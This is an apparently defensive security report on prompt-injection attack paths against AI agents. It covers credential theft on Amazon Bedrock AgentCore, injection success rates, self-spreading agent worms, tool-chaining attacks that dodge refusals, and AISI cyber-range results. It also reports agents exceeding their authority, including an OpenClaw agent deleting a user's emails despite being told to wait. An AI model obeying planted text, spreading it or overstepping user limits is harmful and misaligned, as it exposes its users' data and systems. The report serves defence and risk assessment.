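The test conditions favoured the attacker in some ways. The agents had only brief, general security instructions, and the researchers ensured that the agent would retrieve the poisoned passage. However, the agents ran with an ordinary user's privileges, so if the goal state is an administrator account, the attacker would need further steps after installing the program. All 18 models are well over a year old, so the results are better evidence of how authority passes between agents than of how easily today's models can be manipulated.

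### Broad credentials in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

Shared credentials can remove a step from a path. If the mail assistant and the worker used the same account, an attacker who steered the assistant could run scripts on the document server without involving the worker. Amazon's platform for running agents, Bedrock AgentCore, had a similar weakness on a larger scale.

Each AgentCore agent acts under a role, a named set of permissions. Developers can write the role themselves or have Amazon's starter toolkit create one. In April 2026, the security company Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, reported that the toolkit's roles granted permissions across the customer's whole account. An agent with such a role could read and change other agents' memories, download their code and call them directly. It could also run programs through any of the account's code interpreters.

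Some of these permissions undermined other protections. An attacker needed a hard-to-guess memory identifier to reach another agent's memory, but Unit 42 found the identifier in the agent's packaged code, which the role allowed the attacker to download. Counting the identifier as a barrier would therefore have overstated the path's difficulty. The code interpreters were confused deputies because each ran programs under its own role, so an agent with few permissions could run code through an interpreter with many.

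Amazon told Unit 42 that these roles "should never be used in a production system" and added a warning to its documentation. But the default role still works in production, so a company that forgets to replace it gets no error message. Unit 42 doesn't estimate how many companies have forgotten.

Unit 42's chain started from an agent that the attacker already controlled. In October 2026 the security company Zenity showed how to reach that starting point from a public chat window. *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes how Zenity's researchers built a simple agent with a standard web tool and asked it to fetch its own temporary credentials and send them to an outside server, which it did. The credentials worked outside Amazon's platform, so the researchers could use them from their own computer. The default role gave them access to every AgentCore agent in the same account and region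 (a group of Amazon data centres), including each agent's code, private conversations, memory and stored keys to other services.

Only the first step required a model to follow an attacker's instructions. The rest were ordinary requests to Amazon's cloud, which succeed whenever the role permits them. In the retry formula, p is close to 1 for each of those steps, and t is the time a network request takes. The chance of reaching fifty agents was therefore about the same as the chance of one successful injection. If the role had been limited to a single agent, the same injection would have exposed only that agent.

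Zenity's researchers also planted entries in other agents' memories that made those agents fetch new instructions before every answer. If the goal state is control of every agent in the account and region, this comes close to full compromise. This control also outlasts the stolen credentials, which expire within hours. To get an administrator account, an attacker would still have needed something more, such as a powerful stored key. Zenity attacked an agent it had built, and a customer's agent with better filters might have blocked the first request.

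Zenity reported the credential problem on 25 December 2025 and the broad role on 12 January 2026. Since 14 February, newly deployed agents have used a stricter version of the credential service, which makes the first step harder. The role was unchanged on 22 June. By 29 September, Amazon had removed the permissions to call other agents, read private conversations and retrieve stored secrets, and narrowed others. Zenity doesn't know the exact date of the change.

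According to Cornelißen, Amazon disputes that this was a vulnerability and calls it "expected and documented behavior". The documentation may well have been accurate, but the path to every agent stayed open for more than five months after Zenity reported the role. Changing a default also may not change the roles customers had already created.

An attacker might not need to persuade the model. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports two flaws in AgentCore's software development kit that could let attackers run commands in an agent's sandbox and reach its credentials. Better resistance to prompt injection would not block this route, but giving the agent a role with fewer permissions would limit the damage whether an attacker used prompt injection or these flaws.

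### How often an injection works

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models across 41 scenarios. The agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out a harmful action and its reply gave the user no sign of it. About one in 31 attempts succeeded, 8,648 in total.

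The table adds the one-attempt rates given earlier for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which come from Anthropic's July 2026 tests. The last column is 1 divided by the success rate.

| Model | Test | Success per attempt | Attempts per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Competition | 0.5% | 200 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Competition | 1.0% | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Competition | 1.3% | 77 |
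| Kimi K2 | Competition | 4.8% | 21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Competition | 8.5% | 12 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 0.2% | 500 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic | 3.1% | 32 |

The two tests used different attacks and scenarios, so the table doesn't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol is easier to attack than Claude Haiku 4.5. Developers have since released newer models.

In some ways the competition was easier than a real attack. Participants could read the conversation they were inserting text into and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as an upper limit for attacks that get only one turn.

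However, attacks were harder when they also had to be hidden. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in just over half of those. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 did so in 1–3% of attempts. An attacker who can reach the document server in two minutes may not care what the assistant tells the employee afterwards, so the higher figures are more relevant to that attacker.

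Attack success rates also vary widely between tasks, which an average doesn't show. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 16.2% of attempts when it operated a computer screen and 8.9% when it used tools. At least one attack worked on it in each of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, while attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 worked in only 13. A Claude Opus 4.5 agent whose job resembles one of the other 24 scenarios might withstand hundreds of attempts, but one with a different job might be compromised far sooner than the average suggests.

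Filters can lower these rates further. In a separate test, Unit 42 attacked a demonstration system on Amazon Bedrock that had a supervisor agent and three collaborator agents. The researchers worked out how the supervisor routed requests, found the collaborators, and then sent instructions to them or their tools. When the researchers turned on Amazon's built-in filter, it stopped every attack. However, Dziemian and colleagues note that attackers who adapt to a defence have got past several with a previously reported attack success rate of zero.

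### Why a low rate can be enough

An attacker who will accept any company as a victim can send more messages. At a success rate of 0.5%, one email to each of 1,000 companies produces five successes on average. Against one particular company, 139 attempts at the same rate give slightly better than even odds of at least one success, if the attempts are independent. Agents may process thousands of outside messages, pages and files a day, as Dziemian and colleagues point out, so 139 attempts might not stand out by number alone.

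They would stand out if failed attempts raised alarms. Suppose each failure has a 10% chance of triggering an alarm that ends the attack. An attacker with a 0.5% success rate per attempt would then reach the goal before an alarm only about 5% of the time, by the formula used earlier for paths A, B and C.

But the 0.5% includes every poor idea that participants tried, and an attacker can weed out poor ideas elsewhere before sending anything to the victim. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks against the same models, the attacks on the Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time. An attacker could fail 200 times against a private copy of the agent, then send the victim one email with a 50% chance of working. Raising the success rate from 0.5% to 50% raises the chance of beating the alarm from about 5% to 91%. A low success rate per attempt therefore mainly lengthens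 the attacker's preparation. Once the email arrives, the attack runs as fast as it would on a weaker model.

An attacker would probably do worse than these even odds, because the reruns used the original scenarios. A company's agent will have its own instructions, tools and filters, which the attacker's copy may not match.

Practising on a different model may not help either. Anyone can practise privately on an open-weight model, but none of the attacks that succeeded on one such model, Qwen3 VL, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 carried over much better, succeeding 44–81% of the time on the other models. Anyone targeting a robust model probably has to practise on that model, where its provider has a chance to notice.

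An attacker also doesn't have to start the search again for each victim. One template, with minimal changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Across the competition, successes on each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants showed little sign of running out of working attacks.

In the fellow-agent tests and at AgentCore, only the first step needed an injection, so the whole path was about as likely to succeed as that step. A longer path would offer more protection if every step needed its own injection. Two independent injections that each succeed 0.5% of the time would both succeed in one attempt in 40,000.

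### Approval at the decisive step

The decisive step is the action that puts the system in the goal state. In the attack on the mail assistant, that step is running the script on the document server. Having an employee approve every outgoing reply would not affect this attack, because the script runs without any reply. If someone had to approve each new script, the attack would have to wait for that person, as on path C, and the person might refuse.

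Approval works less well when people have to give it often. Hembree (2026), in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, reports that Amazon's top security engineer considers human approval broken because people's judgement becomes inconsistent with repetition. If an employee read only one request in ten carefully and approved the rest by habit, an attacker's script would get through at least nine times in ten, even though a system diagram would still show an approval step. The probability assigned to that step on an attack graph should be the share of harmful requests that the reviewer approves.

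Harmful requests can also look much like normal ones. The competition's organisers chose actions related to the agent's task, such as marking an important email as read while sorting the inbox. A reviewer who sees only the proposed action might have no reason to object.

An approval rule that exists only in the model's context is even weaker. In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest emails to delete and told it not to act until she said so, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026). The same workflow had worked properly for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the instruction appears to have been lost when the software compressed the history to fit the model's context. The agent began deleting emails, and Yue had to run to her computer because she couldn't stop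 it from her phone.

If the harness had refused to delete anything without a click from Yue, the missing instruction would not have mattered.

### Paths without an attacker

Yue's agent deleted messages without being attacked, because it had access to real mail and nothing outside the model's context stopped it. According to SmarterArticles, researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon reported in October 2026 that agents went beyond what their users had allowed in 19.2% of cases across thousands of test runs.

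That is more than twice the highest injection rate in the table, but the two figures measure different things. An injection counts as a success only if the agent takes the action the attacker wants, whereas an agent can overstep its authority in small ways that harm nobody. Most of these oversteps probably don't lead close to a goal state. But they happen during ordinary work, with no planted text for a filter to find and no series of failed attempts to trigger an alarm.

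An analyst can include these cases in an attack graph by adding a starting position with no attacker. For the mail assistant, that position might be that the assistant sometimes asks the worker for things nobody requested. Suppose a customer wants a price list that has been moved. The assistant could ask the worker to write a script that searches the whole server and opens any folder that blocks the search. This request would follow the same edges as the attacker's, and the worker would run the script with the same permissions. Filtering incoming mail would not prevent this, but limiting the worker to fetching named files would block both requests.

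## How compromise spreads from one agent to many

In most of the attacks so far, the attacker wanted one account or one server. Suppose thousands of companies use the same mail assistant, and an attacker wants to control most of those assistants. The attacker could email every company, or plant text that spreads by itself by making each assistant copy it into outgoing replies. Self-spreading text can also reach agents that take no input from outsiders. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, point out that outsiders can directly reach only a small fraction of the agents in a large collaboration, and that the agents deeper inside may have more authority.

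### Generations and the reproduction number

The first compromised agent is generation 0. The agents it compromises directly are generation 1, the agents those compromise are generation 2, and so on. The reproduction number R is the average number of new agents each compromised agent goes on to compromise. If R stays constant and no agent is reached twice, generation g contains Rᵍ agents.

R is the number of agents each compromised agent contacts, multiplied by the chance p that a contact succeeds. The compromise tends to spread if R is above 1, or, as Papadopoulos and colleagues put it, if each agent meets more than 1/p others. If one contact in five succeeds, each agent has to meet more than five others.

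The table uses two values of R from studies described below. The totals include the first agent.

| Generation | New agents at R = 4.2 | Total | New agents at R = 1.66 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 18 | 23 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 74 | 97 | 5 | 10 |
| 4 | 311 | 408 | 8 | 18 |
| 5 | 1,307 | 1,715 | 13 | 30 |

Solving Rᵍ = N gives g = log N / log R, the number of generations until the newest one contains N agents. At R = 4.2, that is 5 generations for 1,307 agents and 7.4 for 40,000. Because g grows with the logarithm of the population, a population ten times larger adds 1.6 generations at R = 4.2 and 4.5 at R = 1.66.

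Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, tested self-spreading text on three agent frameworks and found that how fast it spread depended mainly on how often the agents woke up to check for work. If agents wake every 30 minutes and pass the text on the next time they wake, five generations of spread take at most two and a half hours.

### AgentWorm

Researchers had built self-spreading prompts by 2024. According to *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), Morris II spread between email assistants that stored incoming mail and retrieved it when writing new messages, and Prompt Infection spread through direct messages between models. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) distinguishes attacks like Morris II, in which the language model is mainly the target or the medium, from worms that use a language model to break into computers.

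*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, March 2026) tested a self-spreading attack on unmodified copies of OpenClaw, which had more than 40,000 active installations. The attacker's text reached the victim agent by one of three routes, which were a web page, an add-on from a public marketplace, and a direct message from another agent. The attacker's action was to collect information about the computer, waste its resources, or take orders from a remote server. A trial succeeded only if the agent saved the text in its own configuration, carried out the action after a restart, and passed the text on while handling an ordinary request. The study ran each combination of route and action 50 times on each of five models, and 63% of the 2,250 trials succeeded.

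| Model | Success on first attempt | Success within three attempts | R with five contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 62% | 84% | 4.20 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 78% | 3.90 |
| GLM-5 | 48% | 56% | 2.80 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 46% | 56% | 2.80 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 22% | 40% | 2.00 |

The paper's estimate of R = 4.20 comes from the most compliant model. It is the model's 84% success rate multiplied by an assumed five contacts per interaction cycle. No one observed one agent compromising four others. With a single attempt per contact, R for Kimi-K2.5 would be only 1.1.

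In another respect the estimates are too low, because they leave out agents that refused the harmful action but still passed the text on. Kimi-K2.5 passed it on in 55% of trials, which gives an R of 2.75 when counting only the spread.

The paper also gives two estimates of how long Minimax agents would take to approach saturation, one of about five cycles and another of seven or eight for a population of 40,000. The longer estimate fits the model better. Agents in the model keep spreading the text in later cycles, so the compromised population grows at most 5.2-fold per cycle. Five cycles would produce at most about 3,800 compromised agents, less than a tenth of the population.

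Attacks through add-ons succeeded most often, at 82%, compared with 55% for direct messages and 51% for web pages. Success also varied with the attacker's chosen action, from 69% for collecting information to 57% for remote orders. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the action makes no difference, but with 750 trials of each, chance is unlikely to explain that gap.

They also followed 90 chains for up to five hops. Chains averaged 4.8 hops through add-ons, 4.1 through web pages and 3.0 through direct messages. Direct-message chains were the shortest because each agent had to write the text out again, which weakened it. In some of Papadopoulos and colleagues' tests, the text kept spreading for ten hops while its original message faded. An attacker who needs agents to do something specific could therefore lose control of them even as the text continues to spread.

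In one published trace, an agent saved the planted text 25 seconds after receiving it and sent it to a newcomer 90 seconds later. At that pace, five generations would take under ten minutes. However, the agent passed the text on only because somebody new joined the channel, and in a quiet channel it might be days before anyone does. Zhang and colleagues expect slower spread outside the laboratory, where agents have other messages to handle and people may notice odd requests.

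### Saturation

As a compromise spreads, more contacts are with agents already compromised. If contacts are random, the effective R is the original R multiplied by the share of agents still uncompromised. An initial R of 4.2 falls to 2.1 when half the agents are compromised and to 1 when about 76% are.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* reports R from simulated outbreaks. Each of 30 simulated people had an assistant with a private memory, and the assistants never messaged one another. Planted text spread between assistants only when one copied it from memory into a document and another read that document. The researchers started with three poisoned documents and ran the simulation three times with each of four models, for up to 60 time steps.

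Agents compromised in the first 15 steps went on to compromise an average of 1.66 others each (R), ranging from 1.3 to 2.1 across the models. For agents compromised in the next 15 steps, R was between 0.4 and 0.9. The median gap between an agent's compromise and the ones it caused was ten steps. The number of compromised agents grew almost linearly, by about one every two steps, and reached 60–100% of the population. These R values are based on only 19 to 30 early cases per model, and the highest value was raised by one agent that compromised 19 others.

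Assistants' limited exposure to poisoned documents held back the spread more than their resistance did. In smaller simulations, an assistant that read a poisoned document adopted the attacker's goal 69–100% of the time, depending on the model, but only 18–55% of the documents that uncompromised assistants read were poisoned. An outside service also helped the attacker by restoring the planted text in each new document. In a separate test without that service, compromised agents left the text out of 32% of their documents at the first hop and about 65% at the next two hops.

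An average R can hide large differences between agents. In the 30-agent runs, 53% of compromised agents compromised no other agents, while the 20% that compromised the most caused 69% of the spread. An outbreak that starts from a single agent can therefore die out immediately even when R is above 1.

### Network shape

The time to compromise every agent grows logarithmically with the population only if each generation keeps reaching new agents. If agents are arranged in a line and exchange messages only with their neighbours, each newly compromised agent after the first generation can reach at most one new agent, so the time grows in proportion to the population. If every agent instead exchanges messages with one central orchestrator, the text can reach all of them in two generations, however many there are.

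Limiting which agents the first compromised agent can message can stop the spread early. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested teams of six coding agents. Far fewer agents adopted the planted ideas when the first compromised agent could message only one other agent, which could message the rest, than when it could message everyone.

Well-connected agents, or hubs, matter most for passing the text on. In the document simulations, the three agents that compromised the most others were each the most widely read in their run. Among agents with at least five turns, well-connected ones were eventually compromised about as often as poorly connected ones (93% and 92%). In the smaller simulations, measures of overall network shape, such as the average number of contacts, did not predict how far the text spread. Those networks were all random graphs in which the text could reach every agent, so this result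 doesn't rule out an effect in networks arranged in lines or around hubs.

Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated thousands of agents that had agreed on one of two words, then added some that always used the other. On the network where contacts were most unevenly distributed, the median share of added agents needed to change the whole population's choice was 3% when they were hubs, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they had few contacts. The study tested persuasion through repeated contact, so these percentages don't apply to prompt injection, where one message can be enough.

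### Mixed populations

Suppose a share s of the agents resists the attack completely. With random contacts, R falls to R(1 − s), so the outbreak shrinks if s is greater than 1 − 1/R. This threshold is 76% of agents at R = 4.2 and 40% at R = 1.66.

How hard it is to make agents resistant may depend on the attack. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a brief warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost immune, and they judge the present risk to be real but limited. Against AgentWorm, the strictest written rules cut success only from 65% to 37% on four models. If each agent had five contacts, R would still be 1.85. The difference may be partly because AgentWorm's text sat in the same trusted configuration file as the rules against it.

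When all agents run on one model, an attack may also either spread widely or not spread at all. Yang and colleagues note that shared models and prompts can make agents behave alike. An average R of 2.1 could then mean that half of all attacks have an R of 4.2 and the other half don't spread. An attacker who can test privately would send only the attacks that spread. For the document attack, finding text that spread took 109 test runs on GPT-OSS-120B and 4,002 on the more resistant GPT-5.6 Luna, with calls to those models costing $1.71 and $198.58. The researchers tuned the text for each model separately, and every agent in a run used the same model, so it is unclear how well one text would spread among agents running different models.

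### Recovery

Yang and colleagues found that researchers have studied recovery much less than spread, especially where poisoned memories, documents or delegated tasks remain after the first compromise. These can restart the spread. For example, resetting an assistant's memory does little if the assistant then rereads the document that compromised it. In the AgentWorm tests, the planted text survived five restarts in all 90 trials. In one of the document simulations, a single document kept compromising new readers for 41 time steps.

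Zhang and colleagues modelled a population of 40,000 agents in which operators clean some of the compromised agents each cycle. Cleaning 5% of them per cycle left 95–97% of the population compromised in the long run, and cleaning half left 37–58%. These figures assume that each agent has five contacts per cycle and that cleaned agents are as vulnerable as before. If each agent had one contact per cycle and attacks succeeded at the average rate of 63%, cleaning half of the compromised agents each cycle would end the outbreak. Fixing the weakness during cleaning would also help, but the model doesn't include that.

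### A privileged chain or broad spread

An attack chain that runs through privileged agents doesn't get longer as the number of agents grows. In one of Zha and Wang's tests, planted text passed in just one handoff from an agent with few permissions to one that could run commands, much as in the attack on the mail assistant.

If a handoff takes as long as a generation, broad spread among equals gives the defender more time than a privileged chain does. At R = 4.2, broad spread needs seven or eight generations to reach 40,000 agents, while a privileged chain may need one or two handoffs. Broad spread is also easier to notice. If each contact succeeds 84% of the time and each failure has a 10% chance of raising an alarm, as in the earlier example, a chain of two handoffs would raise an alarm about 3% of the time. Broad spread with five contacts per agent would produce nearly two alarms on average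 by the third generation.

By then, though, about 97 agents would be compromised, and one more generation would bring the total to 408. Suspending one agent can stop a chain, but stopping a broad outbreak requires lowering R below 1 across the whole population.

Broad spread can also reach a privileged agent by accident. If one agent in 100 holds an administrator account and the text reaches agents at random, there is a 62% chance that the first 97 compromised agents include at least one administrator. A company that counts either outcome as full compromise should therefore plan for it to happen within about three generations, even if taking over most of the agents would require seven or eight.

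## Does a longer path mean lower risk?

A privileged chain of two handoffs gives a defender less time than a spread through seven generations. It is tempting to turn such cases into a general rule that the more steps an attacker needs, the safer the system. The argument for that rule has three premises:

1. Each step may fail, so extra steps lower the attacker's odds of reaching the goal.
2. The defender may notice any step, so extra steps give more chances to stop the attack.
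3. Each step costs the attacker effort, so extra steps discourage attackers or slow them down.

All three are about the attacker's chance of success, but risk also depends on harm. A short attack with a 10% chance of costing a company $1,000 has an expected loss of $100, while a longer one with a 1% chance of costing $1 million has an expected loss of $10,000. The rule that a longer path means lower risk can only be right for paths that lead to the same goal.

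### Steps that fail

The first premise is true when a company adds a required step to an existing path and leaves the other steps unchanged. The attacker's odds can't rise, because every attack that completes the longer path also completes the shorter one. This holds even if the steps depend on one another. But an assessor can't use it to judge which of two different paths is harder, or how much the new step helps.

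To measure how often attacks fail after the first hijacked action, tests must follow them to the end. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists WASP, a 2025 benchmark for web agents, among the tests that cover prompt injection end to end. Other benchmarks give credit for partial progress. In ExploitBench, as Epoch AI describes it, models try to exploit 41 known flaws in the part of the Chromium browser that runs JavaScript. A model can earn up to 16 flags per flaw, from reaching the vulnerable code to running code of its own, and the score is the average share earned. A score of 50% could mean that every attempt earned half the flags, or that half the attempts earned all of them and the rest earned none. A defender would much prefer the first case. According to Mathrubhumi, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, which means it didn't stop partway on any flaw.

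The gap was wide until recently on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attacks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, uses a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. The results below come from *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, and from two later posts, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

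| Model | Token budget | 32-step range | 7-step range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 10 million | 1.7 steps on average | Not finished |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 10 million | 9.8 steps on average | Not finished |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 steps on average | Not finished |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 100 million | 22 steps on average; finished in 3 of 10 runs | Not finished |
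| Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | 100 million | Finished in 6 of 10 runs | Finished in 3 of 10 runs |

Opus 4.6 got halfway through the longer range on average but never finished it. Mythos Preview completed 69% of the steps on average and finished in 30% of its runs. Judging the network by average progress would therefore make it seem weaker than it was.

However, a long path can suddenly stop protecting a network as models improve. If all 32 steps were equally reliable and independent, a 30% chance of finishing would require each step to work 96.3% of the time, and a 60% chance would require 98.4%. An improvement of about two percentage points per step would therefore double the number of complete attacks. Each version had only ten runs, so some of the observed doubling may be chance, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished the range in 3 of 10 runs.

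The two ranges also show that a shorter path can be harder. In April, Mythos Preview could finish the 32-step range but not the seven-step industrial range. AISI notes that it got stuck in the ordinary computing part of that range, so unfamiliar machinery may not explain the failure. The newer version's success rate of 3 in 10 on the seven-step range corresponds to 84% per step, so a step there failed about ten times as often as a step on the 32-step range.

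A failed step doesn't have to end the attack, either. *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark by Jain, Hartmann and Li presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, let attacking models read the defending model's earlier replies, change their approach and try again. The defender treated each message as a new conversation. Across 21 scenarios, attacks succeeded 0–1% of the time on the first turn and 8.3–19.0% within 15 rounds, depending on the defender.

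Repetition alone could explain most of the rise, without attackers learning from their failures. A constant 1% chance of success per round gives a 14% chance of at least one success over 15 rounds. In either case, a tester who stopped after one round would have assigned that step of the attack graph a success probability close to zero.

An average over scenarios can be just as misleading. Overall, attacks succeeded 8.3% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 11.1% against GPT-5.4, a difference that Jain and colleagues treat as negligible. But in one scenario, the rates were 60% for Opus 4.6 and 7% for GPT-5.4. The choice of attacker also mattered, since three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone.

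### Steps the defender notices

An attacker has to avoid detection at every step, so a longer attack should be easier to detect, provided that some of the extra steps look unusual.

Jiang and colleagues tested several kinds of long attack in 644 cases across 28 simulated environments. In one kind, task injection, the attacker plants several texts in the material an agent reads, each leading naturally to the next. The table compares task injection with planting a single blunt message. The last column shows the results with a detector, a small classifier that scans what the agent retrieves.

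| Model | One message | Several messages | Several messages, with detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 81.9% | 93.1% | 6.9% |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.7% | 86.8% | 35.4% |
| GPT-4o | 62.5% | 79.9% | 12.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.1% | 21.5% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.0% | 43.1% | 13.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Without the detector, the longer attack did at least as well as the single message on every model. With the detector, the longer attack's success rate fell sharply on every model where it had been above zero. Jiang and colleagues conclude that defences designed for one-shot attacks don't reliably stop long ones, which seems too pessimistic for this detector. It may have benefited from having several texts to catch, as the second premise predicts, but showing that would require its results against the single message. An attacker who tuned the texts against the detector might do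 better.

The same study provides the main objection to the idea that a longer path means lower risk. In an attack called tool chaining, a malicious user asks for a series of tool calls that are harmless one at a time. This worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 73.3% of cases, compared with 27.2% when the attacker tried to persuade the agent to do the whole malicious task. On Qwen-3, successful chains took an average of 8.5 turns and successful persuasion took 4.6, yet chains succeeded more often (96.3% against 78.1%). Chains were limited to 20 turns and persuasion to seven, so extra tries may explain part of the difference.

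*STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) introduces tool chaining. In its example, an agent carries out three ordinary housekeeping requests. It compresses an important document to save space, deletes the original as a duplicate, and then clears out all compressed files, which destroys the only remaining copy.

Li and colleagues generated 483 such cases automatically. One model planned a chain of two to six tool calls in which only the last call does harm. A second ran each call to check that it worked and revised the chain if it didn't. A third wrote innocent-looking requests for every call except the last, and the researchers put these into the conversation history as if the agent had already complied. The attacking model then had up to three tries at getting the agent to make the final call. Averaged over eight models, it succeeded 80.0% of the time on the first try and 91.2% within three.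 The agents explicitly refused in fewer than 4% of cases.

Those rates measure only the last step, not the odds of completing a whole chain, because the earlier steps were already in the history. Li and colleagues argue that a real attacker could forge such a history, for example through a compromised account. That is possible, but not every attacker could do it. The cases average only 2.8 exchanges each, so they mostly describe short chains. In a smaller test with real file and browser tools, where the attacker didn't know what the system contained, prepared chains succeeded 35.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for an attacker who improvised.

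Removing the history gave a result that matters more for step counts. On 390 of the cases, the final request succeeded 72.8% of the time when the attacker made it alone and 95.1% of the time when the harmless steps came first. The full attack had more tries, which explains some of the difference. But if the history explains the rest, the added steps made the last one easier, so a longer path can be more likely to succeed than a shorter one.

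Li and colleagues also tried five defences on GPT-4.1, all of them additions to the agent's standing instructions.

| Defence | Attack success on first try | Within three tries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 93.4% |
| Marking the user's words with a special character | 85.3% | 92.5% |
| Listing ten kinds of mistake to avoid | 85.1% | 93.2% |
| Summarising the user's intentions so far | 79.3% | 87.0% |
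| Weighing harms and benefits before each call | 58.6% | 86.7% |
| Giving lessons drawn from earlier attacks (ToolShield) | 68.5% | 78.1% |

The defence that weighs harms and benefits did best against a single attempt but lost most of its advantage after two more. ToolShield held up better over repeated attempts but still let through more than three-quarters of attacks. Oddly, letting the attacker read the text of the defence lowered its success rate by 7 to 10 percentage points for the four defences tested this way. The attacker stopped keeping the conversation natural and tried to argue its way around the rules, which gave the agent something to object to.

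All of these defences rely on the agent itself to notice the attack. Li and colleagues didn't test a monitor that reads the logs or tracks changes to the system, which might do much better. For example, a program that counted the copies of a document could block the final deletion without judging anyone's intentions.

Steps an attacker chooses also differ from steps the system requires. The attackers in both studies took extra steps to make the attack more convincing, and they could have stopped when these no longer helped. Together, the studies show that a long record of activity can belong to a well-disguised attack. They don't show that compulsory checks are useless, because the attackers chose their extra steps.

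There is less evidence about real monitoring. In AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, the institute's engineers gave models an ordinary researcher's access to a test copy of their own research platform, and the models found a five-step path to other users' data. A basic commercial alerting product raised no alarm about the autonomous agent. A more advanced system flagged some of the activity, including repeated attempts to assume credentials. Those attempts were part of the search for a path, and an attacker who already knew the five steps might well have made far fewer of them. How much a defender sees may therefore depend more on how much trial and error the attacker needs than on how long the path is.

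### Steps that cost effort

The third premise is hard to dispute when the attacker is human. AISI first estimated that the 32-step attack would take an expert 14 hours, and later raised the estimate to 20 hours. Longer attacks also take AI attackers more tokens. According to *Measuring AI Agents' Progress*, the number of steps completed rose with the logarithm of the number of tokens, with no sign of levelling off. This means that each tenfold increase in tokens adds roughly the same number of steps.

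The best quantitative evidence that a longer path means lower risk is the number of tokens needed to get further along it. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and took Opus 4.6 from 9.8 steps to about 16. If each tenfold increase kept adding about six steps, the last 16 steps would have required nearly 400 times as many tokens again. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85, so a complete attack would have cost more than $30,000, which few criminals would spend on a small company.

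The estimate didn't hold for the next model. Mythos Preview finished the range in April, two months after Opus 4.6 came out, within the same 100 million tokens. An assessor who values a long path by the effort needed to attack it today has to expect that value to drop without warning.

Attackers also pay less if they use less capable models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 comparison, puts a run of that size at $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, two models anyone can download. On the 32-step range, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a closed model released almost seven months earlier. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether such stalls come from one difficult step or from trouble sustaining a long plan. If one difficult step is the cause, the other 31 add very little protection against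 that model.

On 1 December, AISI published results from a harder range called Zero Energy. Its earlier ranges contained a weak route for models to find, but the designers planted none in this one (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). They spent five months building it (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). The attacker's goal was administrative control of the research part of a company network.

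GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra cut the median time by almost two-thirds, to 15.4 hours, and the median cost to $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

These prices will rarely deter anyone who can get such a model without its safeguards, which AISI had switched off for the test. Time is still an obstacle, since 15 hours would give an alert security team a good chance to intervene. But *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the network had automated protection on its computers and no person or AI responding to incidents. One of Windows' protections for stored credentials was also off, for technical reasons. The earlier ranges had no active defenders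 either, and models weren't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. All three ranges therefore test the first and third premises well but don't test the second.

They also test an attacker's own agent. In an indirect injection, the victim pays for the tokens, so once the attacker has written the injected text, a path of six tool calls costs the attacker no more than a path of two. Extra steps add to the attacker's effort only if they make the text harder to write.

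### Where a step count helps

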